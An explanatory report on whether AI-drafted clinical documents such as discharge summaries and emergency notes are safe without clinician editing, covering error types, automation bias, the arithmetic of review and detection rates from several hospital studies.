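# Whether AI-drafted clinical reports and summaries are safe without clinician editing

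## What AI drafts, what clinicians check, and how errors get through

Clinical documents record what a patient reported, what the tests showed, what the clinicians decided and what needs to happen next. Writing them takes a lot of time. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which desk work took up nearly half of clinicians' time. Many hospitals and clinics now use a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to turn notes, recordings or images into a fluent first draft. A clinician then reviews the draft against the source record or what they know of the patient, edits whatever is wrong, and signs it off. By signing off, the clinician takes responsibility for the document and files or sends it.

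Reviewing takes time, and saving time is the main reason to use drafts, so busy clinicians have a strong incentive to cut the review short. The danger depends on the document, how often drafts are wrong, and how much a full review would have caught.

### The documents and their sources

A radiology report is a specialist's written reading of an X-ray or scan. It describes the findings and ends with a short conclusion called the impression. The doctor who ordered the scan acts on the report, often without opening the images. Some AI systems draft directly from the images, while others write only the impression, using findings a radiologist has dictated. To properly check a draft made from the images, a radiologist has to look at them too, which is most of the work of writing the report from scratch.

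When a patient goes home, the hospital team writes a discharge summary. The family doctor learns from it why the patient was admitted, what the hospital did, which medicines changed and which tests or appointments are still outstanding. If the summary leaves out a follow-up scan, there may be nobody who knows to order it. The team draws the summary from the chart, which holds all the notes staff wrote during the stay. Charts are long. Lin and colleagues collected notes from 5,000 hospital stays, and these contained 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per stay. The hardest part to write is the "brief hospital course," a narrative summary of those notes.

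A consultation note records one visit. The same clinician relies on it at the next appointment, and so does any colleague who sees the patient in between. Many clinicians use the SOAP layout: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination and test results), assessment and plan. The source is usually speech, which an AI scribe records, transcribes and turns into a note. *For the record* (2026), a review of this technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, separates transcription from writing the note. Transcription only has to be faithful to what people said, but turning a transcript into a record takes judgment about what is relevant and what is safe to leave out. If the clinic keeps neither the recording nor the transcript, clinicians can check the note only against their memory of the visit.

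In a referral letter, one clinician, typically a family doctor, asks another, typically a specialist, for an opinion or treatment. The specialist's clinic may decide how soon to see the patient from the letter alone, so a missing symptom can delay the appointment by weeks. A model may draft the letter from a recorded visit, the chart, or both. Models also draft replies to messages from patients, who have no medical training and probably no chart to compare the reply with before acting on it.

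### What "skipping editing" can mean

A clinician may read a draft carefully, find nothing to change and sign it. This is review without editing, and it is the correct outcome when the draft is right. A clinician may also sign without reading, in which case the signature implies a check that nobody made. Or an organization may release the text with no clinician involved, where the rules on who must sign allow it.

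Hospital software can log that a draft entered the chart unchanged, but it can't easily show whether the clinician read it carefully before signing, so some of the evidence on reading comes from surveys. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a hospital and its affiliated university in Timișoara, Romania. Of these, 56 used a general-purpose chatbot for documentation at least once a week, mostly ChatGPT and mostly for letters and discharge summaries. They reported checking an average of 70% of outputs line by line before putting them in the record. That figure is self-reported and may be too high, though some of the other outputs may still have had a quick read. Users who trusted the tools more tended to check less, but the correlation was modest (−0.31). Of the 56 users, 36 reported coming across at least one error that could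 have affected a patient's care.

Edit counts are also a poor measure of errors, because a heavily edited draft may have been safe. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analyzed the content of changes to AI scribe drafts. Clinicians corrected names, doses and details of tests, but they also turned long paragraphs into bullet lists, moved surgical history under its own heading and cut repetition.

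### Omissions, fabrications and inaccuracies

Suppose a 71-year-old man's chart records pneumonia, treatment with doxycycline 100 mg twice a day, and a small lung nodule on the X-ray that needs a CT scan in three months. No physiotherapist saw him. The draft summary reads: "Admitted with pneumonia. Treated with doxycycline 200 mg twice a day. Seen by the physiotherapist and discharged home."

The wrong dose is an inaccuracy, meaning that the draft misreports something in the source. The invented physiotherapist is a fabrication, a statement with no basis in the source, which many papers call a hallucination or confabulation. The missing nodule is the error most likely to hurt him, and it is an omission, meaning that the draft leaves out relevant information from the source.

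Not all researchers classify errors this way, so their counts may not be directly comparable. Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, describe a summary that changed a patient's "moderate" aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, to "severe." They classed this as a hallucination, but by the definitions above it is an inaccuracy, because the patient did have the condition. Other cases are borderline. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, one AI summary of a simulated record attributed an increase in diabetes medication to worsening diabetes control. The medication had been increased, but the reason was that the patient had tolerated the starting dose.

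Omissions are harder for a clinician to notice than fabrications. A clinician who reads about a physiotherapist the draft invented can question the mention and look it up, but nothing in the draft prompts a question about a nodule it left out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) says an omission "leaves no text to point at." To find one, the reviewer has to go back to the source, decide what matters there, and then check whether the draft covers it.

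Dangerous omissions are even harder to spot because a summary should leave out most of its source, and they look just like the harmless omissions. Lin and colleagues had a language model compare every sentence of the notes with the hospital course that clinicians had written themselves. About 6% of the sentences appeared there directly, another 30% or so were reflected indirectly, and 64% were not reflected at all. (The model's labels agreed only moderately with those of two clinicians, so the percentages are rough.) For a typical patient, clinicians left out around 370 sentences for good reason.

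Omissions also seem to be the more common problem. Kahl and colleagues collected physicians' comments on 147 AI-generated chart summaries, and Lin and colleagues count 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations among them. Fox and colleagues cite three human audits of AI scribe notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. The gap was narrower in GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits, which Lin and colleagues also cite. Of these, 47% had an omission and 42% had a hallucination.

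One experiment cited by Fox and colleagues suggests that human reviewers are not especially bad at spotting omissions. Researchers planted errors in draft replies to patients, and physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of each.

### Documents written by people have errors too

Clinicians' own documents are far from flawless, so an error in an AI draft does not by itself show that the draft is worse than what a clinician would write. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers with audio recorders followed nine emergency physicians in training through 180 patient visits. The physicians thought they were in a time-and-motion study. Counting only entries an observer could check, the observations confirmed 53.2% of the body systems that the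 notes listed as examined. For the "review of systems," the list of symptoms a doctor asks about, the figure was 38.5%.

That second number depends on how the researchers counted a stock phrase. Many notes said that all other systems were negative, which the researchers treated as a claim to have asked about all 14. Without the phrase, observation confirmed 54.2%. The false entries were also mostly in less important parts of the notes. For patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers had not seen the recorded abdominal or genitourinary examination in 3 of 55 cases, compared with 27 of 33 for the recorded ear, nose and throat examination. Physicians seem to pad the parts of a note that nobody will act on. A language model's errors may not be concentrated in those parts.

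Clinicians also leave things out of their notes. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared the notes from 49 filmed visits at US Veterans Affairs clinics with transcripts of the visits. Most of the issues that patients raised were missing from the notes, and nearly half of the notes referred to something the researchers could not verify. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Their standard was stricter than a working clinician would apply, since a good short note leaves some facts out on purpose.

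Comparing AI drafts with physician-written notes is most informative when both cover the same patients. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song and colleagues (2025) found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. The same item was missing from 21 of the 36 notes that six physicians had written by hand for those cases. Song and colleagues took this as a sign that the omitted items were not very important. That is plausible, but it could also mean that people and models overlook the same things.

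### Automation bias

People who check a machine's work tend to accept its output and look less hard for evidence against it than if they had started from a blank page. This tendency is called automation bias. The term comes from 1990s aviation research by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who defined it as using automation as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing."

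The bias has two forms. Researchers call it a commission error when people follow wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, and an omission error when people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An omission error is a person's mistake, and is easy to confuse with an omission in a draft, which is missing information. Both occur when a clinician fails to notice that the nodule is missing, but a clinician who signs off the invented physiotherapist has made a commission error by accepting a fabrication.

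*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the work with Mosier, describes an experiment that measured both forms. Eighty students flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told those students that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The monitor also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. The group with the monitor still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7, because the monitor was usually right.

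In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka told some that they must verify every instruction, put the word "Verify" on screen next to each instruction for half, and gave some a second crew member. None of these measures reduced either kind of error. Teaching students about the bias cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on the events they missed. A hospital policy that clinicians must check every draft looks a lot like telling students to verify every instruction, which did not reduce errors.

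These were students at a simulator, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that experts as well as novices become complacent, paying less attention to a machine that usually works. This happened when several tasks competed for their attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

The standard review of automation bias in medicine is by Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012), with a fuller version in Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012). Four healthcare studies were similar enough to pool. Three gave doctors a computer's interpretation of a heart tracing, and one had nurses look for errors in computer-generated drug orders. Participants made errors in 231 of 427 cases (54%) when shown erroneous computer output. Even without computer output, they made errors in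 172 of 407 cases (42%). Goddard estimated that the erroneous output increased the risk of error by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

Goddard's own experiment had the same mixed result as the one in the flight simulator. Twenty-six British family doctors each wrote prescriptions for 20 invented cases, and could change them after seeing computer advice that was right 70% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. After seeing the advice, they changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases, and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews more recent work on mammograms, which also found that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

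None of this research tested drafted prose. A computer interpretation printed on an ECG is fairly close to a draft report, but a discharge summary is a full page of claims, none of them highlighted, and the clinician reviewing it has often met the patient. These differences could make the bias weaker or stronger.

### The arithmetic of review

What remains wrong after sign-off, the residual error, follows from a short formula:

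residual error = draft error rate × (1 − detection rate) + errors the editor adds

The detection rate is the share of errors in drafts that reviewers correct before sign-off. In an example with invented numbers, 100 drafts contain 20 errors. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors leave 4, and if they add 1 of their own, such as a mistyped dose, the total is 5. If they catch only 30%, which is in the range of the planted-error experiment, they leave 14, and the same added error makes the total 15. If nobody reads the drafts, all 20 errors remain.

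Suppose clinicians writing the same 100 documents themselves would make 8 errors. With the same model, the AI-drafted documents would then be safer than the clinicians' own if the reviewers are good, and more dangerous if the reviewers are poor. The draft error rate alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether a system is safe.

Time has its own formula:

time saved = writing time − (reading time + editing time)

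If a discharge summary takes 20 minutes to write, and the clinician reads an AI draft in 4 minutes and edits it in 3, the draft saves 13 minutes. Reading it without changing anything saves 16, and signing it unread saves 20. But if the clinician reads and edits the draft and also spends 15 minutes checking the chart for omissions, the work takes 22 minutes, 2 more than writing the summary from scratch. Drafts can save even less time on short documents. If a reply takes 3 minutes to write, a draft that takes 3 minutes to read and edit saves no time.

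A large time saving can be a warning sign that a draft wasn't properly checked. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts with the same AI-written brief, a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks it against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, accepts it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves far more time, but someone else will have to find the two wrong figures and deal with the consequences.

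Better drafts lead to fewer errors in signed documents if reviewers stay equally alert. In the earlier example of 100 drafts with 20 errors, reviewers caught 80% and missed 4. If a new model halves the errors to 10, but reviewers relax because they seldom find any and catch only 40%, they miss 6. Including the 1 error that reviewers add, the total rises from 5 to 7. With half as many errors in the drafts, the signed documents contain more errors than before whenever detection drops below 60%, because reviewers then miss more than twice the share they missed before.

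There are decent reasons to expect clinicians to relax their checking somewhat. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output in high-stakes work, cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so each remaining error gets harder to catch as errors become scarcer. Goddard's review found more complacency with aids that were highly but not perfectly reliable. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, they are handling several tasks at once and their shift is ending. Many discharge summaries are checked under these conditions. Backlogs can also reduce checking. In *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of review under time pressure, reviewers pass more drafts unchecked when a backlog builds, and this gets worse when risky drafts become more common.

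It is unclear from theory whether vigilance falls faster than the error rate. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the true error rate keeps checking until the expected benefit of another minute no longer justifies the time. This leaves the same risk in every draft, so a more accurate AI speeds up the work without making the finished drafts more accurate. The finished drafts get worse only if the reviewer trusts the AI too much. Lijo tested this with an AI system as the reviewer, so the result is only suggestive about people. When the reviewer was given an error rate ten times too low, it let a wrong number through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

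The harm from inattention is also limited, because reviewers cannot miss more errors than the drafts contain. In the invented example, a model that made only 3 errors per 100 drafts would let fewer errors through than the original arrangement, even if nobody reviewed its drafts. Skipping review therefore becomes reasonable at some level of accuracy, but it is hard to know when a system has reached it. Lijo works through a case where an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to fix and 10 hours to sort out if it escapes. Checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that a model is that good, someone would have to check 352 drafts of that kind and find no errors. If an escaped error were ten times as serious, as it easily could be in medicine, they would have to check roughly 3,600.

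## Emergency department discharge notes: two studies that measured what editing changes

Emergency department discharge notes are among the easier clinical documents to draft because the visit lasts hours, the record is short, and the note may be a single paragraph. Summaries of longer hospital stays draw on far more material. Emergency notes are also one of the few types of clinical document for which researchers have compared the same notes before and after physicians edited them, which makes it possible to estimate what the editing achieved.

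An earlier study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), counted the errors in unedited drafts. Two OpenAI models from 2023, both now long out of date, summarized the physician's note from each of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Doctors training in emergency medicine checked the summaries against the notes. They found no errors in 33% of the summaries by GPT-4, the newer model, and in 10% of those by GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of GPT-4's fabrications occurred because the hospital had blanked out parts of the notes for privacy, and in 15 cases GPT-4 filled in the gap. One of these was the most dangerous error in the study, a probable stroke in a patient who actually had a migraine. GPT-4 also added follow-up advice that was often appropriate but did not appear in the note. If these two kinds of fabrication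 are excluded, 47% of GPT-4's summaries were error-free. Most errors were minor, with an average score of 0.57 on a harm scale from 0 to 7.

### How the Seoul drafts were made

Song and colleagues ran the larger of the two editing studies, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, at a 2,400-bed hospital in Seoul whose emergency department has about 60,000 visits a year. Their small model has 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It runs on the hospital's own computers, so patient data stays inside the hospital. The team started from Llama 3, a model Meta released for others to build on, and trained it further on about 90 gigabytes of medical text. Two emergency physicians then picked 592 past cases to teach it what the department's discharge notes should contain.

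The team also restricted what the model could read. It received the first emergency record, plus the consultation request if the emergency physicians had called in a specialist, or the list of orders (tests, treatments, medicines and appointments) if they had managed the patient alone. The researchers left out parts of the record they considered unreliable. This probably explains much of the low error rate, but they acknowledge that it may limit the model on very complex cases.

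After the model finishes, fixed rules tidy the wording and add standard sentences about what the physician told the patient. Song and colleagues give the example of a man who fell on the stairs and hurt his right arm. The model wrote that he had an X-ray, stitches and a splint, and went home with medication and an orthopedic appointment. The rules then added that someone had explained the risks of a tiny fracture and a wound infection, and taught him about dressings and stitch removal.

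The rules choose these standard sentences based on the diagnosis, so only someone who was with the patient can check whether the conversation took place. If it didn't, the sentence is a fabrication. The San Francisco reviewers counted return advice as a fabrication when it was missing from the original note. Song and colleagues reported only one fabrication in 50 drafts, so they evidently did not count their standard sentences.

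### Scores for edited and unedited drafts

Song and colleagues chose 50 test cases that the model had not been trained on. Twenty involved no specialist, 20 involved one, and 10 involved several. Six emergency physicians wrote a discharge note for every case from scratch in a simulated version of the hospital's record system. After an hour's break, they got the same cases in a different order and edited the draft already in the form.

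This gave 300 sets of three notes: one written from scratch, the unedited draft and the edited draft. Three other emergency physicians, with six to nine years of experience, scored the notes from 1 to 5 without being told which was which. The average scores were:

| | Written from scratch | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
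| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The raters preferred the drafts to the physicians' own notes on everything except conciseness. They judged the edited drafts more concise than the unedited ones, but slightly less complete and less correct. Editing made no difference to clinical utility on average, but it made the drafts more useful when the emergency physicians had managed the patient alone and less useful when a specialist had been involved. At face value, the physicians could have left the drafts for those 30 more complicated cases unedited, and the only drawback would have been somewhat less concise notes.

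For five of the six physicians, the edited notes were closer in wording to the draft than to the note the same physician had written from scratch earlier that day. Song and colleagues conclude that the physicians were mostly adapting the draft to their own style. Trimming would explain why the edited notes were rated more concise and less complete, but it is less clear why they were also rated less correct. The physicians may have introduced mistakes, or the raters may have assumed that a fuller note was more accurate.

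### How far to trust the scores

Edited and unedited drafts differed in correctness by 0.07 points, equivalent to raters taking one point off one in every 14 edited notes.

The raters also disagreed a lot about correctness. Their agreement was 0.39, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the other three qualities, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Random disagreement doesn't favor one kind of note over another, and most of it cancels out over hundreds of ratings. But correctness should be the most factual of the four qualities, and the raters seem to have had no shared way to establish it.

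The raters may not have seen the source record. Song and colleagues describe a screen that showed the three notes together but do not mention the record. Without it, a rater can judge only whether a note is plausible and consistent with the other two. The rater cannot detect a finding that all three notes omit. If only one note mentions a splint, the rater has to guess whether that note invented it or the others left it out. A rater who guesses wrong could give the note with the fabrication a higher score for completeness.

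The raters also saw each unedited draft six times, once for each physician, with different notes next to it each time, so they could have learned to recognize it. Song and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the first time each rater scored each case. Edited drafts were still more concise than unedited ones, but no other difference between them was statistically significant. Edited drafts kept a clear advantage over notes written from scratch only in clinical utility (4.43 against 4.17).

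The finding that editing made drafts less complete and less correct is therefore weak, but the repeat analysis doesn't refute it. That analysis used only a sixth of the ratings and could easily have missed such a small difference. I think editing changed average quality very little in either direction, and the scores don't support a stronger claim.

Average quality is a poor guide to safety because a rare serious error can lower the average no more than a slight difference in style does. If one draft in 50 contains a dangerous error and scores 1 for correctness instead of 5, the average for all 50 falls by only 0.08, about the same as the gap between the edited and unedited drafts.

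### Time saved

The median time per note was 69.5 seconds when writing from scratch and 32 seconds with a draft. For a physician who discharges 20 patients in a shift, that would save about 12 minutes. Signing the drafts unread would save at most another 11 minutes.

The order of the test probably exaggerates the time saved. Every physician first wrote the 50 notes from scratch, which takes roughly an hour at about 70 seconds each, and saw the drafts for the same cases only a couple of hours later. They already knew roughly what each note should contain, so they could read the drafts faster. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the physicians may also have become quicker with practice.

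The same familiarity probably made errors easier to spot. This familiarity is partly realistic, since a physician writing a real discharge note has usually just seen the patient. But that physician may be looking after several others, and the test did not reproduce the interruptions of a real shift.

PHI Digital Healthcare, which co-owns the model, helped pay for the study. Its researchers supplied the drafts and recorded the times, but took no part in the scoring or the analysis.

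### One fabrication and six omissions

Song and colleagues also searched the 50 drafts for errors, and the results are more informative about safety than the scores. They found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. All six physicians received this draft. Five removed the false statement, but the least experienced left it in.

The formula for residual error from the previous section gives:

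2% × (1 − 5/6) = 0.33%, or 1 note in 300

If the physicians had signed all the drafts unedited, the fabrication would have been in 6 of 300 notes. Editing reduced that to one. But with only one fabrication in 50 drafts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 11%. The 83% detection rate comes from six people's reactions to a single false statement, and a procedure that never happened is fairly conspicuous. One person missing one error is also weak evidence about inexperienced physicians in general.

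Removing one fabrication took physicians roughly 32 minutes. They read and edited each draft in 32 seconds, or about 27 minutes for 50 drafts, which contained one fabrication on average, and they missed one fabrication in six. Some of that time went on style edits, so the checking alone took less. Half an hour is very little time for removing an invented drug allergy or a false stroke diagnosis, but a lot for an invented splint that may only confuse the next doctor.

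The 1 in 300 figure also excludes the six omissions. Each of the six physicians edited every draft, so there were 36 chances to restore a missing item, but the article does not report how often they did.

If each physician had restored only the items they included in the note they wrote from scratch, they would have repaired 15 of the 36 omissions. The other 21 would have left 7% of the edited notes with an omission. This is only a guess, but it shows how the total could be far higher than the figure for fabrications.

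*A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that entered routine use at a hospital in November 2024. Emergency physicians request a draft the same way they would order a medicine, then read it in a pop-up window and decide whether to use it. Before the launch, two physicians rated 100 emergency drafts. The average scores were 4.73 out of 5 for the correctness of the medical information and 3.32 out of 4 for whether the drafts could be used without changes.

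The system also drafts assessments of patients who are about to have an anesthetic, and those did much worse. They scored 3.88 for correctness and 2.58 for use without changes. In 33 of 200 ratings, a physician judged that the draft would negatively influence medical decisions. The same hospital built both tools on the same underlying model, so good results on emergency notes are weak evidence about other documents.

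### A trial in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the second study, a trial conducted during real care and posted as a preprint on medRxiv in October 2026. Researchers randomized 153 children going home from a pediatric emergency department. For half of them, staff assembled the discharge documents from standard templates. For the other half, a language model running on local computers wrote a draft, which physicians reviewed before sign-off. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with template documents and 58 with drafts, leaving out almost a quarter of those randomized.

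The main outcome was families' understanding of the information, which did not improve (difference between groups −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). The researchers also compared the drafts with the final documents, and those results are directly relevant to clinician review.

Physicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. The drafts contained 22 unsupported additions, which are fabrications, and the physicians removed 18. The model had also spelled out 22 abbreviations wrongly, and the physicians corrected only 6. The detection rates are:

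- unsupported additions: 18/22 = 82%
- wrong abbreviation expansions: 6/22 = 27%

Both rates are uncertain because there were only 22 errors of each kind. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 60% to 95% for the additions and from 11% to 50% for the abbreviations. They don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

A wrongly expanded abbreviation is an inaccuracy rather than a fabrication. For example, "CP" in a child's record can stand for chest pain or cerebral palsy. A physician who has just examined the child would probably notice that mistake, but many wrong expansions are less obvious. An invented treatment conflicts with what the physician remembers doing, whereas a wrong expansion may sound sensible, so the physician has to remember the original shorthand or look it up to catch the error.

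Yesil concludes that doctors skim past these errors. That seems likely, and 27% is close to the share of errors physicians caught when researchers planted them in draft replies to patients. However, some physicians may have noticed a wrong expansion and left it because it did not matter, and the record of edits would look the same as if they had missed it.

The drafts had 44 errors of both kinds combined, and the physicians corrected 24 of them (55%). The other 20 stayed in the final documents, about one for every three children. Nobody rated any discrepancy in the physicians' final records as seriously consequential, in either group. This is reassuring about typical errors, but 58 drafted records are too few to rule out rare serious ones. If 5% of such records had a serious error, a sample of 58 would still contain none about one time in 20.

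Yesil reports no error count for the template documents, so it is unclear whether the drafted ones were worse than usual. The summary also has no figure for omissions.

### Why edit counts do not measure safety

The detection rates from the two studies look like this:

| Error in the drafts | Chances to correct it | Corrected | Detection rate | Left after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: invented splint and dressing | 6 | 5 | 83% | 1 in 300 notes |
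| Seoul: omissions | 36 | Not reported | Unknown | Unknown |
| Children's trial: unsupported additions | 22 | 18 | 82% | 4 in 58 documents |
| Children's trial: wrong abbreviations | 22 | 6 | 27% | 16 in 58 documents |

Physicians in the children's department edited 48 of 58 drafts (83%), yet most of the wrong abbreviations were left in. If the ten unedited drafts had an average number of errors, they contained about 8 of the 20 that remained, and the other 12 would have been in drafts that a physician had edited. A hospital would normally have a log of the edits but not the error counts, so a manager could easily mistake the high editing rate for proof of careful checking.

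An edit log records what a physician changed, but judging how well the physician checked the drafts also requires knowing how many errors they contained. Imagine a physician who receives 100 drafts, two of which contain one error each, and corrects only those errors. A colleague receives 100 drafts with 40 errors in total, rearranges the paragraphs in 80 of them and corrects 10 errors. The log shows edits to 2% of the first physician's drafts and at least 80% of the second's, yet the second physician's documents still contain 30 errors while the first's contain none.

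Many edits aren't corrections. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a paper on improving models with clinicians' edits to hospital summaries, has rules for combining a draft with the clinician's version. Under these rules, differences in wording alone don't count. A detail's absence from the clinician's version is also not enough reason to delete it, because many details found only in the draft are clinically valid.

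The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. In one of the paper's examples, a draft states that a patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the clinician wrote that the team had treated the patient for possible sepsis. Adding "possible" is a one-word edit, but it could change how the next doctor treats the patient. Such changes seem to be common. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI scribe drafts with the final notes and found that when clinicians replaced text, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. A log of edits would not show whether the draft was overconfident or the clinician was just being cautious.

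Omissions are the hardest errors to see in a log, because a clinician who misses one leaves the text unchanged. In a small experiment in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians reviewed summaries for missing information. Without software to help them, they found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions, or about half on average. The clinician who found 20% could still have made many other edits.

A low edit count is just as ambiguous, since an unchanged draft may be correct or unread. Recording how long physicians spend on each draft would help identify those signed within a second or two, but it would not have exposed the wrong abbreviations if the physicians read and believed them.

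Yesil recommends software that compares unedited drafts with the final records. Hospitals should keep the drafts, because they cannot calculate a detection rate without them. But the comparison shows only what changed. An abbreviation that the physician left alone is identical in both versions, whether it is right or wrong. To find the errors the physician missed, someone has to check a sample of the drafts against the source, list the errors, and count how many remain after sign-off.

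## Hospital discharge summaries: error counts in studies and results in use

An emergency visit usually has one main note, written by a doctor who was there for most of it. After a week on a ward, the chart holds an admission note, a note from each ward round, specialists' opinions, perhaps an operation note, and test results filed separately. About 80% of a hospital's electronic record is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, 2026). Often one clinician has to summarize the patient's chart, and that clinician may have met the patient only near the end of the stay.

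Chart entries also contradict one another because doctors revise their diagnoses. Suppose a woman comes in on Monday short of breath. The admitting doctor records pneumonia and starts antibiotics. On Wednesday a scan shows a blood clot in her lung, so the team replaces the antibiotics with a blood thinner. She goes home on Friday with a test for a clotting disorder still pending. "Pneumonia" may well appear in more notes than "clot," especially if staff copied earlier notes forward. The discharge summary should give the clot as the diagnosis and tell her family doctor to look out for the test result. It could get both of these wrong even if every sentence in it matches a note in the chart.

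### Errors counted against the notes

The most careful count of errors is in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, San Francisco. Williams also led the San Francisco emergency study. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative section of the summary for 100 hospital stays. For each stay, two hospitalists, doctors who specialize in ward patients, separately checked the AI's version and the physician's against the notes without being told which was which. A third person merged their lists. The reviewers were trained beforehand, and eight did poorly enough to need retraining, so these errors are not easy to classify, even for experienced doctors.

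The average number of errors per summary was:

| | GPT-4 Turbo draft | Physician's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Fabrications | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The AI drafts had 60% more errors than the physicians' summaries, mostly because they left out twice as much. The physicians' summaries had slightly more fabrications, though the difference could be due to chance. Some of those "fabrications" were probably true, since a physician who treated the patient may know things that nobody wrote down, and the reviewers could only mark these as unsupported.

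The reviewers also scored each error for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the averages were almost identical, at 1.35 for the drafts and 1.34 for the physicians' summaries. Six errors in the drafts and five in the physicians' summaries scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. Ten of those 11 were omissions. When the reviewers scored each summary as a whole, the drafts averaged higher for harm (0.84 against 0.36), perhaps because they contained more errors, but both averages were below the score for mild anxiety or discomfort. In all, 22 physicians, including some who receive discharge summaries in primary care and nursing facilities, rated overall quality about equally, at 3.67 out of 5 for the drafts and 3.77 for the physicians' summaries.

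This comparison is between unedited drafts and finished documents, so the formula for residual error can show how good the editing would need to be. To get from 2.91 errors down to the physicians' 1.82, reviewers would have to correct 37% of them without adding any. For omissions alone, they would have to restore 51%, which is demanding. Physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions planted in draft replies to patients, and the three clinicians in the small experiment on missing information found about half on average. An editor who fixed the visible mistakes in these drafts without checking the chart would probably have signed summaries with more omissions than physicians leave in their own.

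These results are for GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, so they shouldn't be taken as current error rates. However, the sample makes them look better than they would have been on a typical ward. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues included only stays of three to six days under a single hospital service, with notes short enough for the model they had originally planned to use. Of 145,501 stays in the hospital's database, 6,189 qualified, or about 4%. The study included no patients who spent three weeks in hospital and moved between departments, whose charts are the hardest to summarize.

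### Errors reported by the physicians using the drafts

Stanford researchers tested a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in real care through a tool called MedAgentBrief. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the tool writes a first draft from the admission note and the latest daily note, then goes through the other notes in date order, revising the draft and adding citations. From August to October 2025, it ran every night for patients on a 24-bed unit, and the unit's 11 hospitalists received the drafts by email and could use or ignore them. Of the 384 patients who went home during the ten weeks, 219 (57%) had a discharge summary that included the AI's text.

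François Grolleau, April Liang and their colleagues published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. The physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in 2. They rated 88 of the unedited drafts as having no potential for harm, 11 as having potential for mild harm (which they thought unlikely in 9 of them) and 1 as likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* gives 21 for mild harm, but that must be an error, because the ratings would then add up to 110.

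The draft with the moderate rating correctly recorded that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the oral ones to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. This omission made a true statement misleading, since a family doctor could easily have concluded that one infection was still being treated. Two independent investigators later decided that the draft posed no risk.

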